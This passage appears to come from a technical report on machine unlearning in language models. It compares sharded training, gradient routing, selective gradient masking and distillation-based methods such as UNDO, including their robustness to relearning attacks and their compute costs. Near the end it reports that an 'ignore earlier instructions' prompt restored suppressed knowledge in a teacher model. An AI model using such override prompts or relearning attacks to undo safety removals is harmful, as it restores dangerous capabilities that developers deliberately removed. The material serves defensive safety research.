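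If the slices are trained only in the order 1-2-3, a deletion from slice 1 switches off every adapter. To avoid this, Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues train several copies with the slices in different orders. With three slices, the orders could be 1-2-3, 3-1-2 and 2-3-1. After a deletion from slice 1, the copy with the order 2-3-1 still has two working adapters. If a deletion from slice 2 follows, that copy has none left, but the copy with the order 3-1-2 still has one. They show that there is no need for more orders than slices.

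S3T is exact in the sense that nothing still in use depends on the deleted record. But when the developer switches off an adapter, the model also loses what that adapter learned from other people's records, so it may be worse than a model fine-tuned again on all the remaining data. As with SISA, random deletions soon affect most slices. With five shards of four slices each, 100 random deletions would affect about 19.9 of the 20 slices on average and leave almost no adapters working.

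The method doesn't cover the pretraining data, so it can't remove a capability that the model learned before fine-tuning. If no data ever has to be deleted, the developer has done several rounds of fine-tuning instead of one and still has to run one model per shard. That may be acceptable, because adapters take far less compute to train than the base model.

### Routing gradients when labels are incomplete

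All these methods require the developer to know where the unwanted data is. For capability removal, this means relying on imperfect filters again. If some virology papers end up in FlexOlmo's public data, deleting a virology expert doesn't remove what the public model learned from those papers.

In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) trained a 28-million-parameter model on simple children's stories. The forget set was the 20% of stories that mentioned forests, trees or woodlands. In one version, each layer had one expert for these stories and another for the rest. When only some of the forest stories were labelled, deleting the forest expert made the model better at predicting such stories. The other expert had learned from the unlabelled forest stories and a much larger set of ordinary ones.

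Their own method keeps the whole model active on all text and controls only which weights learn from it. If $a$ is a layer's activations and $m$ is a mask of ones and zeros, the layer passes on

$$m \odot a + (1 - m) \odot \text{stop}(a)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries and "stop" leaves a value unchanged but blocks its gradient. The output is always $a$, so the model's predictions stay the same. In the backward pass, though, the gradient flows only where the mask is one.

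The full procedure has three steps:

1. Add new neurons to some of the layers.
2. Train the model from scratch. On chosen tokens in the labelled forest stories, the new neurons learn normally, while the original ones in those layers learn slowly, not at all, or even in reverse.
3. Delete the new neurons, then fine-tune very briefly on ordinary stories to repair the damage.

When labels were incomplete, gradient routing produced a model that was worse at forest stories than one trained on filtered data, both immediately and after fine-tuning on 64 forest stories. When labels were complete, filtering was the most robust method, and gradient routing did no better than RMU after fine-tuning, once Cloud and colleagues corrected for gradient routing's general loss of quality. Gradient routing's advantage over filtering therefore seems to come from how it handles forest stories that the labels missed.

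Cloud and colleagues call this effect *absorption*. Training on labelled forest stories builds features in the new neurons that help predict such stories. Those features are also active on unlabelled forest stories and already predict much of the text, so the original neurons have less to learn. The separate forest expert couldn't do this, because the model never used it on unlabelled stories.

Absorption can extend beyond the labelled examples. Researchers training a 303-million-parameter model routed only the token "California" to a single dimension of the activations. After training, the tokens most closely aligned with that dimension also included Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, which the researchers had not routed.

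A larger test was less conclusive. The researchers routed 20 virology-related tokens to certain neurons of a 0.7-billion-parameter model. Deleting those neurons at first raised the loss on ordinary web text by 1.94, more than the 1.69 increase on dangerous biology. After the researchers repaired the model with ordinary text and then fine-tuned it on two biology documents, the biology loss was 0.18 above its original value and the ordinary loss was 0.03 above its original value. This shows selective removal, but fine-tuning on two documents is a very mild test of whether the model can relearn what was removed.

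### Selective gradient masking step by step

Shilov and colleagues developed a variant called selective gradient masking, which resisted relearning about as well as strict filtering in their Wikipedia experiment. Before training, they reserve one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden feedforward units in each layer for the unwanted subject. They call these the forget parameters and the rest the retain parameters.

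They then divide the training data into three groups. Documents that the classifier assigns to the unwanted subject with high confidence go in the forget group. Some documents that are clearly about other subjects go in the retain group, and everything else is unlabelled.

| Data | What the developer does | Forget parameters | Retain parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget group | Runs the whole model, then sets the gradients of the retain parameters to zero | Learn | Stay the same |
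| Unlabelled | Trains normally | Learn | Learn |
| Retain group | Sets the forget parameters to zero while running the model | Stay the same | Learn |

After training, the developer permanently sets the forget parameters to zero. By then, the retain group has already trained the model to work without them.

Shilov and colleagues mainly change where Cloud and colleagues' mask applies. Cloud and colleagues block gradients at the activations, which also changes the gradients that reach earlier layers and disrupts their training. Their method also lets unwanted text update some weights that stay in the model. Shilov and colleagues compute all the gradients for that text normally, then discard those for the retain parameters just before the update.

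The result is approximate even with perfect labels, because when the model trains on unlabelled text, the forget parameters affect its predictions and therefore the gradients for all the other weights. Some influence of the unwanted data can reach the retain parameters this way. A developer could largely prevent this by dropping the unlabelled group and setting the forget parameters to zero when training on any document not labelled as unwanted. But for the part of the model that remains, this would be equivalent to ordinary filtering, and the forget parameters would not absorb unwanted examples that the labels missed.

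### Missed examples and leakage

To test the method with imperfect labels, Shilov and colleagues trained 64-million-parameter models on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish, deliberately leaving some of the Spanish stories unlabelled. With data filtering, the model's loss on Spanish fell quickly when even a small share was unlabelled, but with gradient masking it fell much more slowly. When 1% of the Spanish was unlabelled, the masked model ended up almost as bad at Spanish as one trained with a perfect filter.

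The masked model was also somewhat worse at English, with about the same English loss as a filtered model that had completed 80% of its training. Still, at any given English loss, it was worse at Spanish than the model whose filter had missed 1%.

They also varied both kinds of labelling error. Masking removed more Spanish than filtering at nearly every setting except perfect recall, where the two did equally well. Its advantage was largest when the classifier found between 40% and 80% of the Spanish.

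*Leakage* expresses the effect of the missed examples as a ratio. Shilov and colleagues trained ordinary models on English with increasing amounts of Spanish, and looked for the amount that gave the same Spanish loss as the masked model. In one run, they left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled, and the masked model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000. The leakage was therefore

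$$\frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.7\%$$

For data filtering, leakage is 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from every document that the filter misses.

Leakage fell steadily as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. In the largest model, it stayed between 0.5% and 2% even when up to 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled. If the trend continued, masking would become more useful in larger models, where missed documents are most worrying. But the models spanned only a factor of eight in size, and the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of size, because larger models were also trained on more data and had a smaller share of forget parameters.

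The percentages may also be too low. Zeroing part of a model can leave some tokens with artificially tiny probabilities, which raises the loss without removing any more knowledge. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this in their main results, but not when they measured leakage.

Shilov and colleagues also looked for direct evidence of absorption by measuring how strongly unlabelled text would change each part of a trained model, relative to the size of that part's weights. Spanish text mostly changed the forget parameters, and English text mostly changed the retain parameters. However, the retain parameters received updates of similar size from both languages, so update size can't fully explain why so little Spanish leaked into them. They suggest that the direction of the updates matters too.

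The unlabelled Spanish stories in this experiment were a random sample, so they closely resembled the labelled ones. A real classifier may miss an entire branch of a subject, which would resemble the labelled data less. The California result suggests that absorption can extend to related material, but it doesn't show how far.

### The compute penalty and the model before removal

The Wikipedia experiment is a more realistic test because its labelling errors were not artificial. At any given level of general knowledge, the masked model was worse at biology than models trained with either the weak or the strict filter. The results were similar when Shilov and colleagues tried to remove military knowledge instead.

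They also converted the losses into compute, much as Rathi and Radford did. An unfiltered model would need about 6% less compute to match the masked model on general knowledge, although they give the figure as 5% elsewhere. On medicine, chemistry and environmental science, it would need 38% less. The corresponding figures were 7% for the weak filter and 67% for the strict filter, so masking preserved more of these neighbouring subjects than strict filtering did.

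The gap between masking and filtering is larger than 6%. The filtered models had the same total compute and used more of it on general text, so they did better on general knowledge than the unfiltered model. The masked model trailed the filtered models by the equivalent of roughly 14% to 17% of their compute.

Even a 6% penalty is expensive for a large model. If the penalty were the same for a run like Grok 4's, estimated earlier at $578 million, it would come to about $35 million, compared with a few hundred thousand dollars for filtering. The developer would still need a classifier to label the data. Masking therefore makes most sense when missed documents pose a serious risk and better labels are hard to get.

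If the developer never removes anything, the penalty depends on how strictly they separated the two kinds of parameters. With the default settings, most of the model's weights never learned from the articles labelled as biology, and before any removal the model was about as good at biology as an unfiltered model trained with only 15% of the compute.

Shilov and colleagues also tried a looser version, with more forget parameters and some shared weights that all the data could update. Before removal, its biology knowledge matched that of an unfiltered model trained with 70% of the compute. After removal, the equivalent figure was 12%, compared with about 5% for the filtered models. A single training run would produce both a full model for trusted users and a restricted one, but the restricted model would have more biology knowledge than one trained on filtered data.

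## Distilling an unlearned model into new weights

A developer has to plan sharding, expert modules or gradient masking before training starts. For a model that is already trained, Lee and colleagues propose suppressing the unwanted subject with a short fine-tune, then training a new model to copy the fine-tuned one. This needs few labels, but it may save less compute than their headline figures suggest.

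### Copying a model that no longer shows the knowledge

The basic method is called *Unlearn-and-Distill*. The developer first applies gradient difference, maximum entropy or RMU to the original model, which becomes the teacher. The developer then trains a student with the same architecture, starting from random weights, to reproduce the teacher's output probabilities on the original pretraining text. That text doesn't need labels, so the Korean documents stay in.

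It may seem odd that a student can read a billion tokens of Korean without learning the language. The reason is in the loss, which is the KL divergence between the teacher's probabilities $p$ and the student's probabilities $q$. If $z_j$ is the score from which the student computes its probability for token $j$, then

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z_j}\, D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = q_j - p_j$$

In ordinary pretraining, $p_j$ would be 1 for the token that came next and 0 for every other token, which is how a model learns Korean. In distillation, the real next token doesn't enter the loss. If the developer used maximum entropy to make the teacher, $p_j$ is about 1/256,000 for every token, whatever the Korean text is about. The student only has to learn to recognise Korean and give every token about the same probability.

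The teacher's weights may still hold a lot of Korean, but the student learns only from the teacher's outputs. In *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, a later personal essay, first author Bruce Lee connects this to research on "subliminal learning". That research found that a student can pick up a teacher's traits from seemingly unrelated data, but only if both models started from the same weights.

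### Results for the three methods

Lee and colleagues tried all three unlearning methods in both the language and arithmetic settings. In all six cases, the student relearned the removed subject substantially more slowly than its teacher, and in some it was nearly as slow as the retrained model.

The quality of the teacher mattered. In the language setting, maximum entropy raised the loss on Korean from 3.47 to 12.38, close to the loss of a uniform guess, and raised the loss on English only from 4.94 to 4.99. RMU damaged English more, raising its loss to 5.46 even at the lowest learning rate tested, while the Korean loss reached only 7.27.

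The weakest result came from RMU in arithmetic. The original model got 87.5% of addition and subtraction problems right and 86.8% of multiplication and division problems. Maximum entropy lowered these scores to 80% and 1.3%, and RMU lowered them to 62% and 6.8%. The student of the RMU teacher relearned multiplication and division more slowly than its teacher, but it was much less robust than the other students.

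One likely reason is that accuracy counts only a model's top answer, while distillation trains the student on all the teacher's probabilities. Suppose a teacher gives the right product a probability of 0.3 and a wrong one 0.4. The teacher gets the question wrong, but the student still learns that the right product is a likely answer. A developer who checks only the teacher's accuracy would miss this.

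Finding a good teacher can take several attempts. With gradient difference on the arithmetic task, raising the learning rate from $7 \times 10^{-6}$ to $8 \times 10^{-6}$ lowered accuracy on multiplication and division from 83% to 1.5%. At $2 \times 10^{-5}$, accuracy on addition and subtraction fell to 18%. But each attempt took only ten training steps, so a developer can try many learning rates before starting the long distillation run.

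### Starting from damaged weights

A student with random weights has to learn everything from scratch. Distillation also takes more compute per token than ordinary training, because the teacher has to run a forward pass on each token. This raises the compute per token from 6 to 8 FLOP per parameter.

In the language setting, the student trained for one pass through about two billion tokens of English and Korean, according to its listed training settings. The retrained model trained on one billion tokens of English. Unlearn-and-Distill therefore took about $2 \times 8/6 \approx 2.7$ times as much compute as retraining.

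To reduce this, Lee and colleagues developed *UNDO*, short for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs. The student starts as a damaged copy of the teacher, and distillation repairs the damage. Its starting weights are

$$\theta_{\text{start}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta + \alpha\beta N$$

where

- $\theta$ is a weight of the teacher, after unlearning;
- $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much damage to do;
- $N$ is a random number of the kind that developers use to start a new network;
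- $\beta$ scales that random number.

The student is an exact copy of the teacher when $\alpha = 0$, and an ordinary random network when $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 1.

Take a single weight of 0.05 and a random number of −0.04, with $\beta$ at 0.1, the value in most of the experiments. For $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\alpha = 0.8$, the formula gives

$$0.8 \times 0.05 + 0.2 \times 0.1 \times (-0.04) = 0.0392$$
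$$0.2 \times 0.05 + 0.8 \times 0.1 \times (-0.04) = 0.0068$$

The first student keeps 78% of the weight and the second about 14%. In both cases, most of the change comes from shrinking the old weight, not from the noise. This fits Lee and colleagues' finding, from varying both settings, that $\alpha$ had a large effect on robustness and on the training needed, while $\beta$ mattered much less. Shrinking without any noise also worked.

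Shrinking the weights also leaves the student related to the teacher, because it preserves their relative sizes. If hidden traits pass more easily between models with a shared starting point, a lightly damaged student could inherit traits that a randomly initialized one would not. Lee doesn't apply the subliminal learning results to UNDO in his essay, but they may help explain why more damage produces more robustness.

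### How much robustness the compute buys

Lee and colleagues tested eleven values of $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.8, using teachers made with maximum entropy. They trained each student until it reached 95% of the teacher's performance on the subjects to keep, or until it had seen the pretraining data once. They then fine-tuned it on the removed subject and calculated

$$\text{robustness} = \frac{P_{\text{UNDO}} - P_{\text{unlearned}}}{P_{\text{retrained}} - P_{\text{unlearned}}}$$

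Here $P$ is each model's performance on the removed subject after the relearning attack. A student that recovers as much as its teacher scores 0, and one that recovers no more than the retrained model scores 1. For example, if relearning brings the teacher to 80% on multiplication and division, the retrained model to 50% and the student to 65%, the student's robustness is $(65-80)/(50-80)$, or 0.5. The formula compares scores after a fixed amount of fine-tuning, so a robustness of 0.5 does not mean that an attacker needs half as many steps as with the retrained model.

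Compute here is the student's training steps divided by the retrained model's. In the language setting, robustness rose roughly in proportion to compute, and even $\alpha = 0.2$ helped noticeably. In the arithmetic setting, meaningful improvement required an $\alpha$ of at least 0.55.

In a public discussion of the paper, Lee's team and their critics both summarized this curve as roughly 30% of the compute for 50% of the robustness. Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher who has also studied unlearning, thought this was far too much compute. He had hoped for nearly full robustness at about 1% of the compute, and guessed that adding noise only to the relevant weights might get closer to that. Lee's team agreed that targeted noise was promising, but replied that developers previously had no way to get part of the robustness for part of the compute.

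Distillation is expensive for a large model. If each step processes the same number of tokens, 30% of the steps takes 40% of the compute, including the teacher's forward passes. For a run like Grok 4's, priced earlier at $578 million, that would cost about $231 million for half the robustness.

### Checking the 60–80% claim

Lee and colleagues report that UNDO, at its strongest setting, matched the robustness of retraining with perfect filtering, used 60–80% as much compute, and needed labels for 0.01% of the data. The compute figure needs several adjustments.

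The first is the compute needed to run the teacher. Including it multiplies the 60–80% by 8/6, giving 80–107% of the compute for retraining, so the method saves at most a fifth and could take slightly more compute than retraining. Storing the teacher's outputs would help only if the developer reused them. With a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens and two bytes per probability, the outputs for a billion tokens would fill about 512 terabytes. Keeping only the most likely tokens would take much less space, but the student would then train on incomplete targets.

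It is also unclear which run the percentages refer to. The formula divides by the retrained model's steps, and in the language setting that model trained on one billion tokens. But an appendix describes the training needed at $\alpha = 0.6$ as about 35% of the "pretraining corpus", which in this setting was two billion tokens. If 60–80% is also a share of two billion tokens, the student trained on more text than the retrained model.

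The steps may not be comparable, because the listed settings give 400 passages per step for pretraining the language models and 240 for distillation. If Lee and colleagues compared raw step counts, the comparison would overstate UNDO's compute relative to retraining, since each of the student's steps used only 60% as much text as a retraining step.

The table includes the teacher's forward pass and restates the 60–80% figure as a share of the retrained model's compute under each combination of these assumptions.

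| The percentages refer to | Same amount of text per step | 240 passages per step against 400 |
|---|---|---|
| The retrained model's one billion tokens | 80–107% | 48–64% |
| The original model's two billion tokens | 160–213% | 96–128% |

The top row fits the published formula better. The arithmetic setting avoids the problem because the original and retrained models both trained for 1,000 steps with the same batch size. If the range applies there, the answer is 80–107%. The factor of two would also mostly disappear for a subject like dangerous biology, because after removing a few percent of the corpus, the retrained model would still train on nearly as much text as the original.

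The comparison also favors UNDO because training stopped once the student reached 95% of the teacher's performance, and unlearning had already weakened the teacher. In arithmetic, the target was therefore about 76% on addition and subtraction, below the original model's 87.5%. The comparison counts all of the retrained model's steps, even though that model might have reached the same target earlier. A fairer test would stop both models at the same score.

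Results from small models may also overstate how much compute distillation would take a commercial developer, relative to retraining. One of the paper's authors was surprised that full distillation took about as much compute as retraining, and suggested that the models' pretraining had been too short, which made the compute needed for retraining look small. The original model's English loss of 4.94 supports this, since guessing uniformly among about 140 tokens would give the same loss. The author also suggested that learning might be faster with a different distillation temperature, a setting that controls how even the teacher's probabilities are.

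The figure for labelled data is about right, though possibly a little low. The maximum-entropy fine-tune for language ran for 100 steps on batches of four passages of up to 2,048 tokens each. That is at most 819,200 tokens of Korean, or 0.04% of two billion, though many passages were probably shorter. The developer also needs a similar sample of English.

### When a company plans to distil anyway

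The added cost is much lower for a company that already distils a large model into a smaller one to reduce running costs. The company would pay for the distillation anyway, so unlearning adds only a short fine-tune of the teacher.

Suppose the teacher has 70 billion parameters and the student 7 billion. Distillation takes $6 \times 7 + 2 \times 70$, or 182 billion FLOP per token. To use a teacher trained on filtered data, the company would first have to retrain it, at 420 billion FLOP per token. If both runs used the same number of tokens, unlearning the teacher instead of retraining it would save about 70% of the total compute.

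The larger model would still have the knowledge in its weights, so this helps only if the company keeps that model private. Lee and colleagues used students the same size as their teachers in their main experiments, so it is uncertain how robust a much smaller student would be.

### The test on Gemma-2-2B

For a more realistic test, Lee and colleagues used Google's Gemma-2-2B and Li and colleagues' questions on dangerous biology and cybersecurity. Google has not released the two trillion tokens it trained the model on, so Lee and colleagues distilled on 300 million tokens they chose themselves, or 0.015% as many. These were mostly from educational web pages and Wikipedia, with some written instructions and answers.

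Finding suitable unlearning data took work too. Methods other than RMU did badly with Li and colleagues' forget and retain texts, especially in biology, perhaps because the two collections differ in many ways besides how dangerous their contents are. A model can then learn to tell them apart by style. Lee and colleagues had Google's Gemini Flash turn both collections into questions and answers, so that the main remaining difference was the subject. A developer may need few labels for this method, but the labelled examples have to differ mainly in the knowledge to be removed.

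With so little text, they could repair only light damage. The table shows accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, after different amounts of shrinking followed by distillation. Guessing would give 25%.

| $\alpha$ | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

They therefore used $\alpha = 0.25$ without noise, far below the 0.6 in their main comparisons on the small models. UNDO made both maximum entropy and RMU more resistant to relearning in biology and cybersecurity. But it lowered MMLU accuracy by 4.88% on average, and other methods achieved a similar balance between general ability and resistance.

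Two of these rival methods aim for robustness without rebuilding the model. *Sharpness-aware minimization* looks for weights where small changes have little effect on the outputs, and *representation noising* makes the model's activations on the forget set more random. In the small language and arithmetic experiments, both deteriorated a lot over 500 steps of relearning, while UNDO deteriorated much less. UNDO showed no such clear advantage in the Gemma experiment.

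Lee and colleagues blame the shortage of training text, and expect a company with its full corpus to do better. This is plausible, because in the small experiments $\alpha = 0.6$ required about 20% of the pretraining corpus in arithmetic and 35% in language. The same shares of Gemma's corpus would be 400 to 700 billion tokens, over a thousand times what they used. At 8 FLOP per parameter per token and the training speed achieved in *Deep Ignorance*, that would take roughly 4,400 to 7,700 GPU-hours, or $10,000 to $18,000 at $2.35 an hour. A well-funded laboratory could afford to try this with a substitute corpus. Until someone does, the Gemma result is weak evidence for UNDO on large models.

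### Is this filtering by another name?

Roger's main objection was that distilling an unlearned model might amount to filtering the data. As he understands RMU, the treated model behaves roughly as if it followed a rule: produce noise if the text looks harmful, and otherwise behave normally. A student trained on its outputs learns to do the same. A developer could get much the same result by training a classifier on the same small labelled sample and using it to decide which tokens to skip or replace with noise.

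If so, Unlearn-and-Distill saves compute mainly because one model serves as both classifier and teacher. Roger suspected there were better ways to save that compute, such as adding a small classification output to the teacher.

Lee's team gave two reasons to prefer unlearning to filtering. First, developers can observe the unlearned teacher's behavior and adjust it before the expensive run, whereas they can't see a filter's effect until the new model has finished training. This matters most when a capability comes from combining documents that each look harmless, because a filter might remove none of them. Second, unlearning requires labels for only a tiny part of the corpus, while filtering requires a decision about every document.

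Roger's reply to the second point seems right. A classifier makes those decisions, and its developer also labels only a sample. For instance, the number of labelled examples O'Brien and colleagues used was about 0.05% of the number of documents in their corpus. Comparing labels for 0.01% of the data with labels for all of it greatly exaggerates the difference in labelling.

He also doubted the first point. Since unlearning by fine-tuning is shallow, a teacher that refuses to help with a bioweapon may still predict papers on the subject well, and the student would learn from those predictions. To find out, the developer has to check the teacher on the relevant pretraining text, which is about as informative as checking a classifier on it. The point about combinations of harmless documents is harder to dismiss, but the paper gives no example where unlearning removes such a capability and filtering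 does not.

Roger also thought that a half-strength version of UNDO would save too little to justify the risk of damaging an expensive model. He later accepted that a version using about 10% of the compute could be a useful trial before a full distillation run.

### How a teacher can leak knowledge

Addie Foote, one of the paper's main contributors, pointed out a problem with combining filtering and distillation. The student learns from the teacher's predictions, and if the teacher still has the unwanted knowledge, its predictions can reveal that knowledge even on harmless text.

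Her example was a company with data centres in two places, one of them secret. The developer removes every sentence about the secret location, but the corpus still has a harmless sentence giving the location of the other data centre. When predicting the place name in that sentence, the teacher might assign 50% probability to the public location and 40% to the secret one. Ordinary training would reward the student only for predicting the public location, but distillation also teaches it the secret one because it trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities.

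Foote and her co-authors had seen something like this in preliminary experiments with simple children's stories. They filtered out the unwanted stories before distillation, but the student still did well on that type of story. The remaining stories were probably so similar to the unwanted ones that the teacher's predictions on them carried information about the unwanted type. In the language setting, filtering followed by distillation worked, presumably because the teacher rarely predicts Korean words when given English text.

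Having the teacher unlearn first should help, because it changes the predictions the student learns from, but it doesn't always solve the problem. In another small experiment, the researchers made a teacher unlearn stories about trees and distilled it into a new student, which still relearned them quickly. They expected that a model trained on filtered stories would not have relearned them as quickly.

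Roger guessed, with about 60% confidence, that an RMU teacher would leak as much as an untreated one on any text it does not detect as harmful, because its outputs on that text would hardly have changed. Foote expected the small differences in outputs on harmless text to matter, but neither had tested this.

A small experiment could settle much of this by training three student models from the same labelled sample: one distilled from an unlearned teacher, one distilled from the original model on filtered text, and one trained on the filtered text without a teacher. Relearning tests on all three would show how much of the knowledge targeted for removal reaches the student by each route. At the size of Lee and colleagues' language models, the computing would cost between a few dollars and a few hundred dollars.

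The model trained without a teacher can't have this kind of leakage. Training it also takes 6 FLOP per parameter per token instead of 8. A developer with a good classifier and no plans to distil therefore has little reason to choose Unlearn-and-Distill over retraining. Unlearn-and-Distill makes more sense when distillation is already planned, or when suppressing a behaviour is easier than recognising the documents it came from.

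Leakage is a bigger problem for data deletion. The deleted records may have affected the original model's predictions on every subject, including subjects that unlearning left alone, and the student copies those predictions. If the original model got better at mathematics from the deleted records, the student could inherit the improvement without training on them. Distillation therefore doesn't count as exact unlearning.

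### Whether robust unlearning can be cheap

Lee concludes that efficient and robust unlearning of a finished model may be impossible. He argues that training produces weights that are useful for many predictions at once, rather than storing each capability in a separate place, so removing one capability means rebuilding much of the structure that supports others. A method that changes the weights only slightly leaves that structure in place, and fine-tuning can quickly restore the capability.

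On this view, damage to the weights is necessary for robustness but not sufficient. The right amount of damage probably depends on the model's size, how long it trained and the capability to be removed, so developers still have to run relearning tests. Lee thinks it is better to unlearn before a planned distillation or to prepare for removal during pretraining, for instance with the gradient masking of Shilov and colleagues.

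He admits he has no formal proof, and his experiments cover only a few methods and small models. Roger expected later work to find much better trade-offs than UNDO's.

There seems to be no published replication of UNDO on a larger model, but several papers from 2026 test related ideas. *SHRED* (2026) uses *self-distillation*, in which a model learns from an edited version of its own outputs. It lowers the scores of selected tokens and leaves the rest alone, so it doesn't need a retain set. After a brief fine-tune on the forget set, the SHRED-trained model's score on questions about the removed material rose by 0.15, compared with 0.67 for RMU and 0.47 for negative preference optimization, a more stable relative of gradient ascent.

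*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) also improves a fine-tuning method by targeting weaker patterns in the model's activations that other methods tend to miss. Among models that had forgotten to a similar degree, those trained with the new method recovered less on held-out questions after relearning.

These results are evidence that fine-tuning methods can become more robust without much extra compute. They don't refute Lee's claim, which is about resistance to a determined attacker. Beating RMU in a short test is also a much lower standard than matching a retrained model.

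Two other papers use distillation but keep the original weights. In *DUET* (2026), the teacher is a model whose prompt tells it to avoid a subject, and the student learns to behave the same way without the prompt. An instruction to ignore earlier instructions raised the teacher's score on Harry Potter questions from 4.5 to 37.6, nearly the untreated model's score, but raised the student's only from 6.0 to 7.3. So distillation made the suppression much harder to undo with a prompt, but the test didn't include fine-tuning the student.

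*Divergence Decoding* (2026) uses two auxiliary models to correct the original model's outputs while it runs. To avoid running three models at once, a developer can then fine-tune the original model to match the corrected outputs on the forget set. Lee and colleagues trained an original model to copy a retrained one, and it quickly relearned what it was meant to forget. The model fine-tuned on corrected outputs also starts from undamaged weights, so it would probably relearn quickly too.
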